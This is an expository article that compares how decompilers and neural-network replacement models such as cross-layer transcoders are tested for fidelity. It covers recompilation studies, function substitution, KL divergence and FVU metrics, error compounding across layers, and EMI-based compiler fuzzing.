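# Testing decompilers and testing replacement models: when a reconstruction of a program or a neural network can be trusted

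## Decompilers, replacement models and what counts as a correct reconstruction

A decompiler turns a compiled program, the machine code that a processor runs, into source-like code, usually in C. Analysts use decompilers when they have a program but not its source code, for example to study malware, look for vulnerabilities in commercial software, or patch an old program. A replacement model does a comparable job for part of a neural network. Researchers replace some of a language model's layers with an approximation made of parts that a person can interpret, then study the result as a stand-in for the original model. In both cases, people draw conclusions about the original from a reconstruction that can be wrong even when it is readable and plausible.

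Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compared reverse engineering a neural network to reverse engineering a compiled program. The network's parameters correspond to the program binary, and its architecture to the processor or virtual machine. Its activations (the numbers it computes on a given input) correspond to the program's memory, and its interpretable features to variables. Olah expected reverse engineering a network to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program.

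### What compilation discards and how a decompiler works

Compilers drop, simplify or optimise away variable names, types, comments and the neat nesting of loops and conditions, which help people read a program but aren't needed to run it. *A Taxonomy of C Decompiler Fidelity Issues* (Dramko, Lacomis and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a short C function that sets up an encoder. In the source, it takes an encoder record, a buffer, a size and some flags, fills four named fields and returns nothing. After compilation and decompilation, the parameters are named a1 to a4, the record has become memory writes at a1 and at 8, 16 and 24 bytes past it, and the function returns a value. Dramko and colleagues class the missing names and record as readability issues, and the extra return value, which is an error, as a correctness issue. They judge both kinds of issue against the original source.

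Conventional decompilers such as Hex-Rays and Ghidra work in stages, which Abusabha and Hwang (2026), in *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era*, set out in a review of the field:

1. Disassembly decodes bytes into instructions. The tool has to decide where each instruction starts and which bytes are data.
2. Lifting translates the instructions into an intermediate language that depends less on the particular processor. Hex-Rays calls its version Microcode, Ghidra calls its own P-code.
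3. Control-flow recovery builds a graph of which blocks of instructions can run after which, and data-flow analysis traces how values move through registers and memory.
4. Type recovery infers from the way the program uses a value whether it is, say, a pointer, a 32-bit integer or part of a record.
5. Structuring turns the graph into `if`, `while` and `switch` statements, and a final pass prints C.

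In practice, the stages follow this order only loosely, since they feed one another. A wrong instruction boundary or a mistranslated instruction may corrupt everything downstream. Structuring also requires choosing what the output is for. A research decompiler called Phoenix preserved the program's meaning but printed `goto` statements wherever the graph fitted no tidy pattern. Its successor DREAM avoided them, partly by duplicating code. A later system, SAILR, tries to identify and undo the compiler's optimisations to recover something the developer might have written. Since 2018, researchers have also trained neural networks to translate machine code directly into source.

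### Transcoders, cross-layer transcoders and the replacement model

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens and keeps a running vector for each one, the residual stream. Every layer reads from that vector and adds its result back to it. An attention sublayer moves information between token positions, with weights (the attention pattern) that it computes from the input. An MLP sublayer, short for multi-layer perceptron, then works on each position separately: it expands the vector into many neurons, applies a nonlinear function and projects back down. Leaving out normalisation, one layer computes

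$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}_h(x_{\text{pre}}), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}}),$$

where $h$ runs over the attention heads. After the last layer the network turns the vector into scores for the next token.

The MLP neurons are the obvious place to start reading, and they read badly, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A transcoder is one way round this. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, train a much wider layer to imitate the MLP while keeping most of its units silent on any given token:

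$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $x$ is the MLP's input. The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ determines how strongly each unit, or feature, responds, and ReLU sets negative responses to zero. The decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ holds one output vector per feature, and the transcoder's output is the sum of those vectors, each scaled by its feature's activation, plus a constant. Training minimises

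$$\|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda_1 \|z\|_1.$$

The left-hand term measures how far the transcoder's output is from the MLP's. The right-hand term penalises activity, and $\lambda_1$ sets how much accuracy to give up for sparsity. The better-known sparse autoencoder has the same structure but reconstructs its own input, so it shows what a layer represents but not what the MLP does to it.

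Transcoders make the connections between features simple. The direct contribution of an earlier feature to a later one at the same token is the earlier feature's activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. Only the activation depends on the prompt. The dot product is fixed once training ends, so it describes the connection across all inputs, somewhat as a line of code does. Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 random transcoder features and 50 sparse-autoencoder features without knowing which was which, and judged 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the sparse-autoencoder features interpretable. The sample is small and they rated it themselves, but the result gives no sign that transcoder features are harder to interpret.

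A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) lets a feature write to more than one layer. In the version that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed at the AI company Anthropic, the features of layer $\ell$ read the residual stream $x^\ell$ there,

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}),$$

and the estimate of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ adds up contributions from that layer and every earlier one:

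$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

JumpReLU passes a value through unchanged above a threshold and outputs zero below it. The loss again has an accuracy part and a sparsity part, both summed over all $L$ layers:

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\|^2 \; + \; \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\!\left(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\, a_i^{\ell}\right),$$

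with $y^\ell$ the true MLP output, $N$ the number of features per layer, $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ all the decoder vectors of feature $i$ joined end to end, and $\lambda$ and $c$ constants that the researchers choose. Because tanh levels off, a very active feature costs little more than a moderately active one, and the penalty behaves roughly like a count of active features. Other designs do without a penalty coefficient. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains one transcoder per MLP that way, and *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares designs at a fixed budget of 360 active features per token.

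CLTs take a lot of compute to train. With residual vectors of size $d$ and $e$ times as many features per layer, a network of $L$ layers needs $L$ encoders and $L(L+1)/2$ decoders of $ed^2$ weights each, so the number of weights grows with the square of the depth. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites about 3,844 hours on H100 processors for one CLT suite on Gemma-2-9B, a mid-sized open model. Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

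To get from a trained CLT to a replacement model, one runs the original network with a substitution at each layer. The CLT's encoder reads the residual stream, and the sum $\hat{y}^\ell$ goes back into the stream in place of the MLP's output. Attention runs as usual. One complication follows directly. During training the CLT saw activations from the original network, but inside the replacement model it receives activations that its own earlier approximations have already altered, so errors can compound from layer to layer. (For work on a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues use a local replacement model, which freezes attention and normalisation and adds the errors back in.)

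A transcoder can therefore do well layer by layer and still make a poor replacement. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measures reconstruction error and output fidelity separately. Reconstruction error is the gap between a layer's original output and its reconstruction, usually expressed as the fraction of variance unexplained. Output fidelity is how closely the whole replacement model's predictions match the original's. It can be measured by how often the two models agree on the most likely next token, or by KL divergence, which measures how far apart their next-token probabilities are. The transcoders fell between two of the alternatives on variance unexplained, but their KL divergence was substantially higher than that of any variant built from the original neurons.

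### Four senses of "correct"

Take a C function that adds up the whole numbers below $v$:

```c
int sum(int v) {
    int result = 0;
    for (int x = 0; x < v; x++)
        result += x;
    return result;
}
```

Godbolt (2025), in *When compilers surprise you*, compiled a function of this kind with two widely used compilers, GCC and Clang. GCC kept a loop but made it handle two numbers per pass. Clang removed the loop, so the running time no longer grows with $v$ and the program takes the same few instructions for any $v$. For positive $v$, Clang's machine code computes $v + (v-1)(v-2)/2 - 1$, which simplifies to $v(v-1)/2$, the standard formula for the sum.

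Suppose an analyst has only Clang's binary and gets a reconstruction from each of three hypothetical decompilers. The *short formula* returns `v * (v - 1) / 2` for positive `v`, computed in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The *loop* is the function above. The *long formula* follows the binary's sequence of operations, including Clang's 64-bit multiplication.

| Reconstruction | Same outputs on tested inputs | Same outputs on all inputs | Same internal steps as the binary | Same structure as the author's source |
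|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short formula | Yes, for small `v` | No | No | No |
| Loop | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Long formula | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

All three give the *same outputs on tested inputs* if the analyst tries only 0, 1, 10 and 1,000. Software testers call this equivalence modulo inputs. It means that two programs agree on a stated set of inputs, which doesn't show whether they agree on other inputs.

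If a correct reconstruction must give the *same outputs on all inputs*, the short formula fails. It first goes wrong at $v = 46{,}342$, where the product no longer fits in 32 bits although the sum does. At 50,000 the binary returns 1,249,975,000, but the short formula returns −897,508,648 on a machine where overflow wraps round. A reader could miss this in the printed C because the algebra looks right. The criterion also needs a stated input range, because above 65,536 the sum no longer fits in its return type and the C language leaves the result of the author's loop undefined.

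*Same internal steps.* For an input of 50,000, the loop performs 50,000 additions, while the binary gets the same correct answer with one multiplication. A reconstruction that always returns the right number can therefore still mislead an analyst who wants to know how long the function takes, or whether an attacker could stall the program with a large input. How finely to compare the steps is a matter of choice. If GCC had produced the binary, the loop would match it at a coarse level of detail but not at a finer one, because GCC's version adds numbers in pairs.

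The loop has the same structure as the author's source and the long formula does not, which reverses the result for internal steps. Neither property therefore implies the other, and the binary alone is not enough to determine what the author wrote. A contributor to the Rust forum thread *Why does Iterator::fold sometimes optimize to a closed-form formula* noted that the compiler removed such a loop when its condition was `i < n` and kept it when the condition was `i <= n`. Judging similarity to the source is also partly a matter of taste. Dramko and colleagues, for example, count an `if` with its two branches swapped as a harmless difference of style.

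The strictest standard in the decompilation literature requires the reconstructed source to compile to a byte-for-byte equivalent of the original binary. Abusabha and Hwang describe a system for human-guided decompilation, Decompetition, where this is called "perfect decompilation". The loop should pass if it is compiled with the same version of Clang and the same settings, because Clang would turn it into the formula again. So a reconstruction can meet the byte-level test even though its text describes steps that the machine never executes.

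The four senses can also apply to a replacement model, though this extension is an inference. Agreement on tested inputs becomes agreement on a sample of prompts. On the prompts that Ameisen and colleagues tried, their largest CLT for the 18-layer model matched the original's top token about half the time. Sampling cannot establish agreement on all inputs because, as Olah observed, the space of possible inputs grows exponentially with its dimension. Ameisen and colleagues call sameness of internal steps mechanistic faithfulness, and they warn that a replacement model may use different mechanisms from the original network. The cross-layer design adds to that risk because a feature that writes to many layers can combine a chain of steps into one. The result is easier to read, much as the short formula is easier to read than Clang's instructions, but its causal structure differs from the original's.

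### Where the comparison is strained

A neural network has no counterpart to the source code a programmer writes. As Olah pointed out in the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, training goes straight from an objective to parameters. Decompiler researchers can compile a known program, decompile it and compare the result with the original source, as Dramko and colleagues did with 235 functions. Interpretability researchers have no original to compare with when they study a trained language model, so if a CLT feature looks like "the capital of a country", they can't confirm that label by checking it against an original variable.

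The two kinds of tool also have different targets. A decompiler's output is supposed to behave exactly as the binary does, so a single input on which it differs is a bug. In practice decompilers fall short of this, and many favour readable output over guarantees, though Abusabha and Hwang single out one system, FoxDec, for putting sound, verified transformations first. A transcoder minimises an average error over its training text and deliberately gives up some accuracy for sparsity. Some discrepancy on nearly every token is therefore normal, and finding one proves little. Its importance depends on its size, where it falls and whether the claim being made relies on it. A low average error can also hide a bad failure on rare inputs. Barez and colleagues object that researchers have measured CLT fidelity mostly on small models and short sequences, with too little testing on unusual or adversarial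 text, and they advise checking it on the model and task in question.

A full decompiler tries to translate everything in a function, whereas a replacement model built from transcoders leaves attention in its original, opaque form. The nearest software equivalent would be a decompiler that translated arithmetic into C but left every decision about which data to fetch in machine code. Running attention on the original weights helps the replacement model reproduce the original's outputs, but it limits what the reconstruction can explain. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. Their analysis traced the answer "B" to features marking tokens that follow "(b)", but it didn't show how the model had worked out that 1945 was the right option, because that happened in the attention patterns.

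The analogy is strongest in that an analyst with the binary and a researcher with the weights can both run the original on any input they choose, even if its source code is missing or never existed.

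## Running the reconstruction in place of the original

The most direct check on a reconstruction is to run it in place of the original and compare the results. To test a decompiler, the tester decompiles a binary to source code, recompiles that code, and runs the new binary. To test a replacement model, the tester splices the transcoders into the network and runs the rest of the network to get its prediction. The check doesn't require understanding the reconstruction and can catch mistakes that would look convincing to a reader, but it covers only the inputs that the tester runs.

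### Recompiling Java classes

Java makes the procedure easy to follow, because its compilers produce bytecode, instructions for a virtual machine that keep more of the source than machine code does. Harrand, Soto-Valero and colleagues (2020), in *Java Decompiler Diversity and its Application to Meta-decompilation*, put eight decompilers through these steps on 2,041 classes from 14 open-source projects:

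1. Compile a source file with one of two common compilers, javac or ecj.
2. Decompile the resulting bytecode.
3. Recompile the decompiler's output with the same compiler, and stop if that fails.
4. Compare the new bytecode with the old. If they are identical, apart from the order of a table of constants, the decompiled code is equivalent to the original on all inputs.
5. Run the project's own tests that exercise the file, with a limit of 20 minutes in case the decompiled program never stops.

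A file that passes step 5 is equivalent modulo inputs, where the inputs are those covered by the tests the project's developers wrote. The idea came from compiler testing. In an earlier version of the study, *The Strengths and Behavioral Quirks of Java Bytecode Decompilers* (2019), Harrand, Soto-Valero and colleagues said they believed they were the first to apply it to decompilers.

Of the class files, 2,397 were exercised by at least one test (a class counts twice if both compilers produced a version of it). The last column below shows the number of test failures divided by the number of files that recompiled.

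| Decompiler | Recompiled and passed | Did not recompile | Recompiled but failed | Failures among recompiled files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procyon | 1,869 (78%) | 495 | 33 | 1.7% |
| CFR | 1,713 (71%) | 662 | 22 | 1.3% |
| Fernflower | 1,435 (60%) | 941 | 21 | 1.4% |
| JADX | 1,408 (59%) | 911 | 78 | 5.2% |
| JD-Core | 1,359 (57%) | 994 | 44 | 3.1% |
| Jode | 1,161 (48%) | 1,094 | 142 | 10.9% |
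| Dava | 762 (32%) | 1,599 | 36 | 4.5% |
| Krakatau | 724 (30%) | 1,576 | 97 | 11.8% |

CFR's 71% combines two different results. Of its 1,713 successes, 1,114 recompiled to identical bytecode, so they behave like the original on every input. The other 599 only passed the tests, and how much that shows depends on the project. The collections library has 15,067 tests for 301 classes, while the imaging library has 94 tests for 329 classes. A class could be counted if a single test ran some of its code, so a pass in the imaging library may be weak evidence.

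Harrand and colleagues call output that compiles but fails the tests deceptive decompilation. They consider it worse than output that doesn't compile, since it can mislead a reader about what the program does. Procyon decompiles the most files correctly, but when its output compiles, it is more likely than CFR's to be wrong. Some of the failures counted as deceptive are marked in the output. When CFR and Procyon detect a method they can't handle, they may replace its body with a statement that throws an exception and a comment explaining the problem.

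JADX made one of the silent errors in `setServer`, a method in the Bukkit project. The method stores its parameter, `server`, in a class-wide field of the same name, and throws an exception if the field already has a value. The source writes the field as `Bukkit.server`, but JADX shortened this to `server`, which inside the method means the parameter. The decompiled version therefore checks the parameter instead of the field, and throws an exception the first time the program tries to set a server. All 11 tests covering this code failed. A person reading the method could easily overlook the missing prefix. In another case, Procyon left out a type cast, so a date-formatting method called itself instead of a different method of the same name, until the program ran out of stack space.

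A failure to recompile is less serious than a failed test, and sometimes the decompiler isn't the cause. CFR's output for one interface compiled with javac but not with ecj, because ecj rejected an annotation at the Java version that the project targets. Setting a later version fixed it. Of 10,912 failures to recompile across all the decompilers, 712 occurred with only one of the two compilers. The decompilers also tended to fail on different files. Harrand and colleagues used this in a tool called Arlecchino, which merges one decompiler's output with another's at places identified from compilation errors. It handled 37.6% of the classes that all eight decompilers had failed on.

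### Substituting one function in a working program

Recompiling is harder for programs in machine code, and a project's tests check only what their authors thought of. *DecompileBench* (Gao, Cui and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems by replacing a single function in a program and observing how the whole program behaves. Its 23,400 functions come from 130 projects in OSS-Fuzz, a service that looks for bugs in open-source software by running it on many generated inputs.

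To run the decompiled function in place of the original, they overwrite the original's first instructions with a jump to an address stored at a fixed place in memory. They compile the decompiled function as a separate library, which writes the function's address to that place when it loads. The decompiled function may need to call functions that exist only in the original program, so they also look up the addresses of those functions and fill them in before the run.

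The researchers then run the program twice on the same stored inputs. In the first run, the substitute is the function compiled from its real source code. In the second, it is the decompiled function. In both runs, they record how often the program evaluates each condition and how often the result is true or false. The decompiled function passes only if all of these counts match exactly. The first run is a good control because both runs go through the same patching, so a difference between them is unlikely to come from the patching.

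Hex-Rays, the best performer, produced code that recompiled for 58.3% of functions and matched the original's branch behaviour for 41.8%, averaged over five compiler optimisation settings. Without optimisation the figures were 70.6% and 52.3%, and at the most aggressive speed setting they were 51.3% and 36.1%. Ghidra averaged 41.3% and 27.8%. (Learned decompilers all scored below Hex-Rays on branch behaviour.)

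About 28% of the Hex-Rays functions that recompiled failed the behavioural check, compared with 1.3% of CFR's Java files. The gap is probably due partly to C compilers discarding more information than Java compilers and partly to the stricter test used for Hex-Rays, but we can't tell from these two studies how much each contributes.

Branch counts can reveal side effects that a check on return values would miss. If a decompiled function corrupts a global variable and the program later branches on that variable, the counts may change. But if the function computes a wrong number that the program prints and never compares with anything, the counts stay the same. Gao and colleagues suggest extending the method to compare printed output and local variables.

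This substitution is the closest match in software to splicing one transcoder into a network, although the comparison appears in neither literature. In both cases, the tester replaces one part of the original with a reconstruction, leaves the rest in place, and measures the effect downstream.

### Splicing in transcoders and measuring the difference

For a network, the tester runs the original on a set of prompts and saves the output of each MLP and the final next-token probabilities. The tester then runs the same prompts with one or more transcoders in place of the MLPs and compares the results. A transcoder always outputs a vector of the right length, so the spliced network always runs, and no equivalent of a compiler error removes the worst reconstructions early. The tester has to find them by measuring how much the results differ from the original's, and researchers use four main measures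 of that difference.

*Fraction of variance unexplained* (FVU) is a measure of reconstruction error. It compares the transcoder's output $\hat{y}_t$ with the true MLP output $y_t$ over many tokens $t$:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum_t \|y_t - \hat{y}_t\|^2}{\sum_t \|y_t - \bar{y}\|^2},$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the average true output. Suppose the MLP has a single output number, which takes the values 1, 3, 5 and 7 on four tokens, and the transcoder gives 2, 3, 4 and 7. The squared errors add up to 2. The squared distances from the average of 4 add up to 20, so the FVU is 0.10, or 10%. A transcoder that always returned the average would score 100%, and a worse one would score more than that.

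Dividing by the variance makes layers comparable even if their outputs differ greatly in size. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) uses nearly the same ratio in the training loss of transcoders for an image generator, because the size of the MLP outputs varied by orders of magnitude between blocks. The denominator of a "normalised" error is worth checking, because dividing by the sum of the squared outputs instead (84 in the example) would give the same transcoder a score of 2.4%.

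*KL divergence* compares the final predictions. If the original gives token $i$ the probability $p_i$ and the replacement model gives it $q_i$, then

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. *Top-token agreement*, the share of prompts on which the two models have the same most likely token, can point the other way. Here are two invented prompts with three possible next tokens each:

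| | Original | Replacement | KL divergence | Same top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.45, 0.40, 0.15 | 0.40, 0.45, 0.15 | 0.006 | No |
| Prompt B | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.37 | Yes |

Top-token agreement over the pair is 50%. On prompt A the replacement model nearly matches the original, but it fails the agreement test because two tokens with similar probabilities swapped ranks. On prompt B it passes, though it gives the top token a much lower probability than the original does. A tester who reports only one of these measures can therefore miss what the other would reveal.

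*Loss recovered* uses the text itself as a reference. A language model's loss on a token is $-\ln$ of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The tester measures the average loss of the original, of the replacement model, and of the network with the MLP output removed (set to zero or to its average), and computes

$$\frac{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{replacement}}}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{original}}}.$$

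If removing the MLP raises the loss from 3.0 to 5.0, and using the replacement gives a loss of 3.2, the replacement recovers 1.8 of the 2.0 increase, or 90%.

The score depends partly on how badly the network needs the MLP, so 90% doesn't mean that the replacement reproduces 90% of the MLP's behaviour. If removing the MLP had raised the loss to 13 instead of 5, the same replacement would score 98%. Errors can also cancel in the average. A replacement that halves the probability of the right token on one prompt and doubles it on another has the same average loss as the original, so it scores 100% despite being wrong on both.

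### Why 50% and 98.7% are not comparable

Ameisen and colleagues report that their largest CLT for the 18-layer model had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%, averaged across layers, with 88 features active on a typical token. Their largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a more capable model, had nearly twice the error (21.7%), with 235 active features, even though it had three times as many features in total.

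The 50% top-token agreement on the 18-layer model was measured on deliberately difficult prompts. Ameisen and colleagues sampled text of the kind that models see in training and kept only the cases in which the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. They did this to filter out "boring" tokens, presumably such as the second half of a common word, many of which a replacement model would easily get right.

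Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, report 98.7% agreement between Qwen-3 0.6B, a small open model, and a replacement model with one transcoder per layer. They were studying how language models manage a store of facts about a user. Their prompts ask the model to extract a fact from a conversation, decide what to do with a stored fact, or answer a question from memory. Each prompt ends with the opening of a structured record, and Mao and colleagues compare the two models' predictions only for the next token. For the second task, the instructions allow only four operations: ADD, UPDATE, DELETE or NONE. The KL divergence over the 100 highest-scoring tokens averaged 0.0004.

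The prompts alone could account for much of the difference between 50% and 98.7%. A model's top token changes when the replacement shifts the two highest scores, before they are converted to probabilities, relative to each other by more than the gap between them. If the probabilities are 0.45 and 0.40, the gap in scores is only 0.12. If they are 0.98 and 0.01, the gap is 4.6, so a transcoder error that flips the first prediction may leave the second unchanged. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately removed the confident predictions, and Mao and colleagues tested fixed templates at a position where the format narrows the choice.

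When Ameisen and colleagues ran CLTs and per-layer transcoders on the same model and prompts, the CLTs matched the original more often, so the higher figure also doesn't show that per-layer transcoders are better. To compare two replacement models fairly, a tester would need to run them on the same network and prompts, and ideally break down the results by the original's confidence.

There are other reasons for caution about the 98.7%. Mao and colleagues used 50 prompts of each type, so that score is 148 matches out of 150. Two larger Qwen models scored 97.3%, only two matches fewer. Mao and colleagues also don't say whether the replacement model in this test included the error terms they add when tracing circuits. With those terms, the match would be exact by construction, apart from rounding, and we would learn nothing about the transcoders from it.

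In the smallest model, they found no features with a detectable effect on extracting or recalling facts, and they argue that the 98.7% figure rules out poor transcoders as the explanation. That seems too strong. The figure makes it less likely that the transcoders lost something important to these particular predictions. It doesn't show that the transcoders' features divide up the network's computation correctly, since a replacement model can give the right output through a different computation.

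### How errors compound when every layer is replaced

Reconstruction error is measured at each layer given correct inputs, before any errors have compounded. This is one reason an error of 11.5% is compatible with only 50% agreement on difficult prompts.

Let $\delta_\ell$ be the difference between the replacement model's residual stream and the original's at the start of layer $\ell$, over all token positions. For small differences,

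$$\delta_{\ell+1} \approx (I + J_\ell)\,\delta_\ell + e_\ell.$$

The identity matrix $I$ appears because the residual stream carries old differences forward. $J_\ell$ describes how the layer's own output responds to a small change in its input, so it can shrink or amplify errors from earlier layers. $e_\ell$ is the new error that this layer's transcoder adds.

The final error depends on the directions of the per-layer errors and on how later layers change them. The CLT for the 18-layer model covers 17 layers, since the first layer has no MLP. Suppose each of the 17 adds an error of size 1. If the errors point in unrelated directions and pass through later layers unchanged, the total is about $\sqrt{17}$, or 4.1. If they all point the same way, it is 17. If each layer also amplifies the existing error by 10%, it is about 40. These numbers are invented, but the same per-layer average can lead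 to very different final errors, so one can't work out the final error from the average alone.

In real networks, the new error $e_\ell$ may grow as the inputs drift away from the transcoders' training data. Attention also recalculates its pattern from the altered stream, so a small change can make an attention head read from the wrong token. The resulting difference is no longer small, and the approximation above stops working.

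It doesn't take a bad transcoder at any one layer to produce a poor overall result. If each of 17 replacements independently preserved the top token 96% of the time, all 17 together would preserve it only half the time. Errors don't really combine so neatly, but a tester who splices in one transcoder at a time could see 96% at every layer and still have a replacement model that is right on half the prompts. Only running the full replacement model will reveal this. Restoring the original MLPs one by one can then help to find which layers do the most damage. (The effects of deliberate interventions drift across layers too, which matters when confirming a finding on the original network.)

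Errors accumulate differently in software. A correctly decompiled function stays correct even when a faulty one passes it bad data, whereas a transcoder is not guaranteed to stay accurate when its input is wrong. But the larger a decompiled program is, the more likely it is to contain at least one mistake. At CFR's rate of 1.3% per recompiled file, and assuming that errors are independent, a project with 59 classes would have a roughly even chance of containing a file that compiles but behaves wrongly. Gao and colleagues' method cannot measure this risk because it replaces only one function at a time.

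### When reconstruction error and KL divergence disagree

A transcoder with a lower reconstruction error can still be a worse replacement for the MLP, because FVU gives equal weight to squared errors in every direction of the MLP's output, while the rest of the network may depend heavily on some directions and hardly at all on others.

An MLP might have two output numbers. The first has a variance of 9 and no influence on the next token. The second has a variance of 1 and determines the next token entirely. Method X reproduces the first number perfectly and always gives the average for the second, so its FVU is 10%. Method Y does the reverse, so its FVU is 90%. X has a far better FVU but can't predict the next token at all, while Y predicts it perfectly.

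*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found a reversal of this kind in real models. Instead of training new features, the researchers kept the MLP's original neurons and set all but the 32, 64 or 128 most active ones on each token to zero. This worked badly on its own. On Gemma 3 4B, a mid-sized open model, the pruned neurons had a high KL divergence and an FVU above 100%, which is worse than always returning the average. The researchers think the likely cause is an extra normalisation step after that model's MLP.

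They then trained a linear correction for each layer, a matrix that takes the pruned output $y$ and adjusts it:

$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{recon}}\, y + b.$$

With this correction, the neurons' KL divergence fell below that of the transcoders, while their FVU stayed substantially higher. The pattern held across models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. The choice of method therefore depends on whether the criterion is reconstruction error (FVU) or output fidelity (KL divergence).

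Adding a second trained matrix, which feeds the layer's input directly into the estimate, reduced the FVU further but did not improve the KL divergence. This suggests that some reductions in reconstruction error make no difference to the prediction. With that addition the neurons also beat the transcoders on FVU, so the reversal holds for the simpler correction but not for this one.

The researchers conclude that much of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction without being relevant to the model's behaviour. The experiment gives this some support, but the comparison wasn't quite even. They trained the corrections partly to minimise KL divergence, on the same text collection they later used for evaluation. Unlike a standard transcoder, a correction trained on the final prediction can learn to preserve the directions that matter most, and perhaps to offset errors from other layers. Transcoders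 might also improve with the same extra training, and testing this would be the obvious next experiment.

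## Generating test programs that expose decompiler errors

To find decompiler errors that a project's own tests miss, testers generate or alter programs and check how each one behaves after decompilation and recompilation. Most of the techniques come from compiler testing, where researchers first needed an oracle, a way to tell whether a given run was right or wrong. Regehr describes this need in *Finding Compiler Bugs by Removing Dead Code*. When a compiler translates a new program, the tester doesn't know what the result should print.

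One way to find compiler bugs is to give the same program to several compilers and compare the results. Csmith generates random C programs for this purpose. It has exposed a few hundred bugs in GCC and LLVM (the project that includes Clang), but most of them made the compiler crash. Random programs seldom trigger the more dangerous bugs, in which the compiler silently produces wrong code.

### Changing code that never runs

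Le, Afshari and Su (2014), in *Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs*, found a way to test a compiler without comparing it with a second one. They run a program on chosen inputs, record which lines execute, and change only the lines that don't. The altered program must behave as before on those inputs, so any difference after compilation is due to a compiler error.

A ten-line example shows how this works:

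```c
int price(int n, int member) {
    int total = n * 5;
    if (n > 100) {
        total = total - 50;
        log_bulk(n);
    }
    if (member)
        total = total - 2;
    return total;
}
```

A tester calls `price(3, 1)` and gets 13. The two lines inside the `n > 100` branch never ran, so the tester can delete them, rewrite them or add to them, and the call must still return 13. To test a decompiler, the tester compiles the altered version, decompiles it, recompiles the result and makes the same call. If $C$ stands for compiling, $D$ for decompiling, $P$ for the original program and $Q$ for the altered one, the requirement is

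$$C(D(C(Q)))(i) = P(i) \quad \text{for every tested input } i.$$

Editing unused code may seem pointless, but it can change the machine code that does run. As long as the branch calls `log_bulk`, the processor has to jump past it when `n` is small. Without the call, the compiler can drop the jump, compute `total - 50` every time and use a conditional-move instruction to pick one of the two values. The decompiler then has to turn that instruction back into a condition. If it gets the condition the wrong way round, the call returns −37. (The same call would not catch a decompiler that printed `total - 5` in place of `total - 50`, because the faulty line still wouldn't run.)

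Le and colleagues found one such bug in Clang with their tool, Orion. They started with a function from GCC's test suite that makes ten checks and aborts if any fails. None fails, so Orion could delete five of the abort calls without changing the result. This made the function small enough for Clang to copy into its caller. There, one optimisation combined three one-byte fields into a single four-byte read, and another treated that read as running past the end of the record and left out the code that filled in the record. Each optimisation had been tested, but this program was the first to combine them in this way.

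In eleven months, Le and colleagues reported 147 confirmed bugs in GCC and LLVM, most of which made the compilers generate wrong code. A follow-up by Sun, Le and Su, *Finding Compiler Bugs via Live Code Mutation*, extended the method to code that does run. An undated tally on UC Davis' *emi project* page lists 1,602 bugs, 1,007 of them fixed.

A decompiler tester has less need for an oracle, because the original binary already provides the correct output. EMI probably helps decompiler testing mainly by turning one valid program into many, each of which compiles to somewhat different machine code.

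### DecFuzzer and dewolf

Liu and Wang (2020), in *How far we have come*, applied EMI to C decompilers with their tool DecFuzzer. They altered programs from Csmith, compiled and decompiled them, and recompiled the result. They then compared the original and recompiled versions by the sum of their global variables at the end of a run. Where a piece of the decompiled code wouldn't compile, they replaced it with the original source.

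Researchers found 1,423 test programs that triggered errors in four popular decompilers. They traced the errors by hand and identified 13 bugs in the two open-source ones. This kind of testing usually finds far more failing programs than bugs, since one bug can cause errors in hundreds of programs. The number of failing programs therefore reflects how often the bugs appear in that sample, and is a poor measure of how many bugs there are.

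Liu and Wang concluded that researchers had been too pessimistic about decompilers, though they also found that type recovery and optimisation still cause errors. But Abusabha and Hwang note that Liu and Wang's tool, DecFuzzer, mostly tested x86 programs compiled without optimisation, and that it excluded structs (C's record type), arrays, `switch` statements, strings and floating-point constants. In practice, analysts usually work with optimised software that is full of these constructs. Gao and colleagues object more broadly that programs generated by Csmith lack the complexity of production software.

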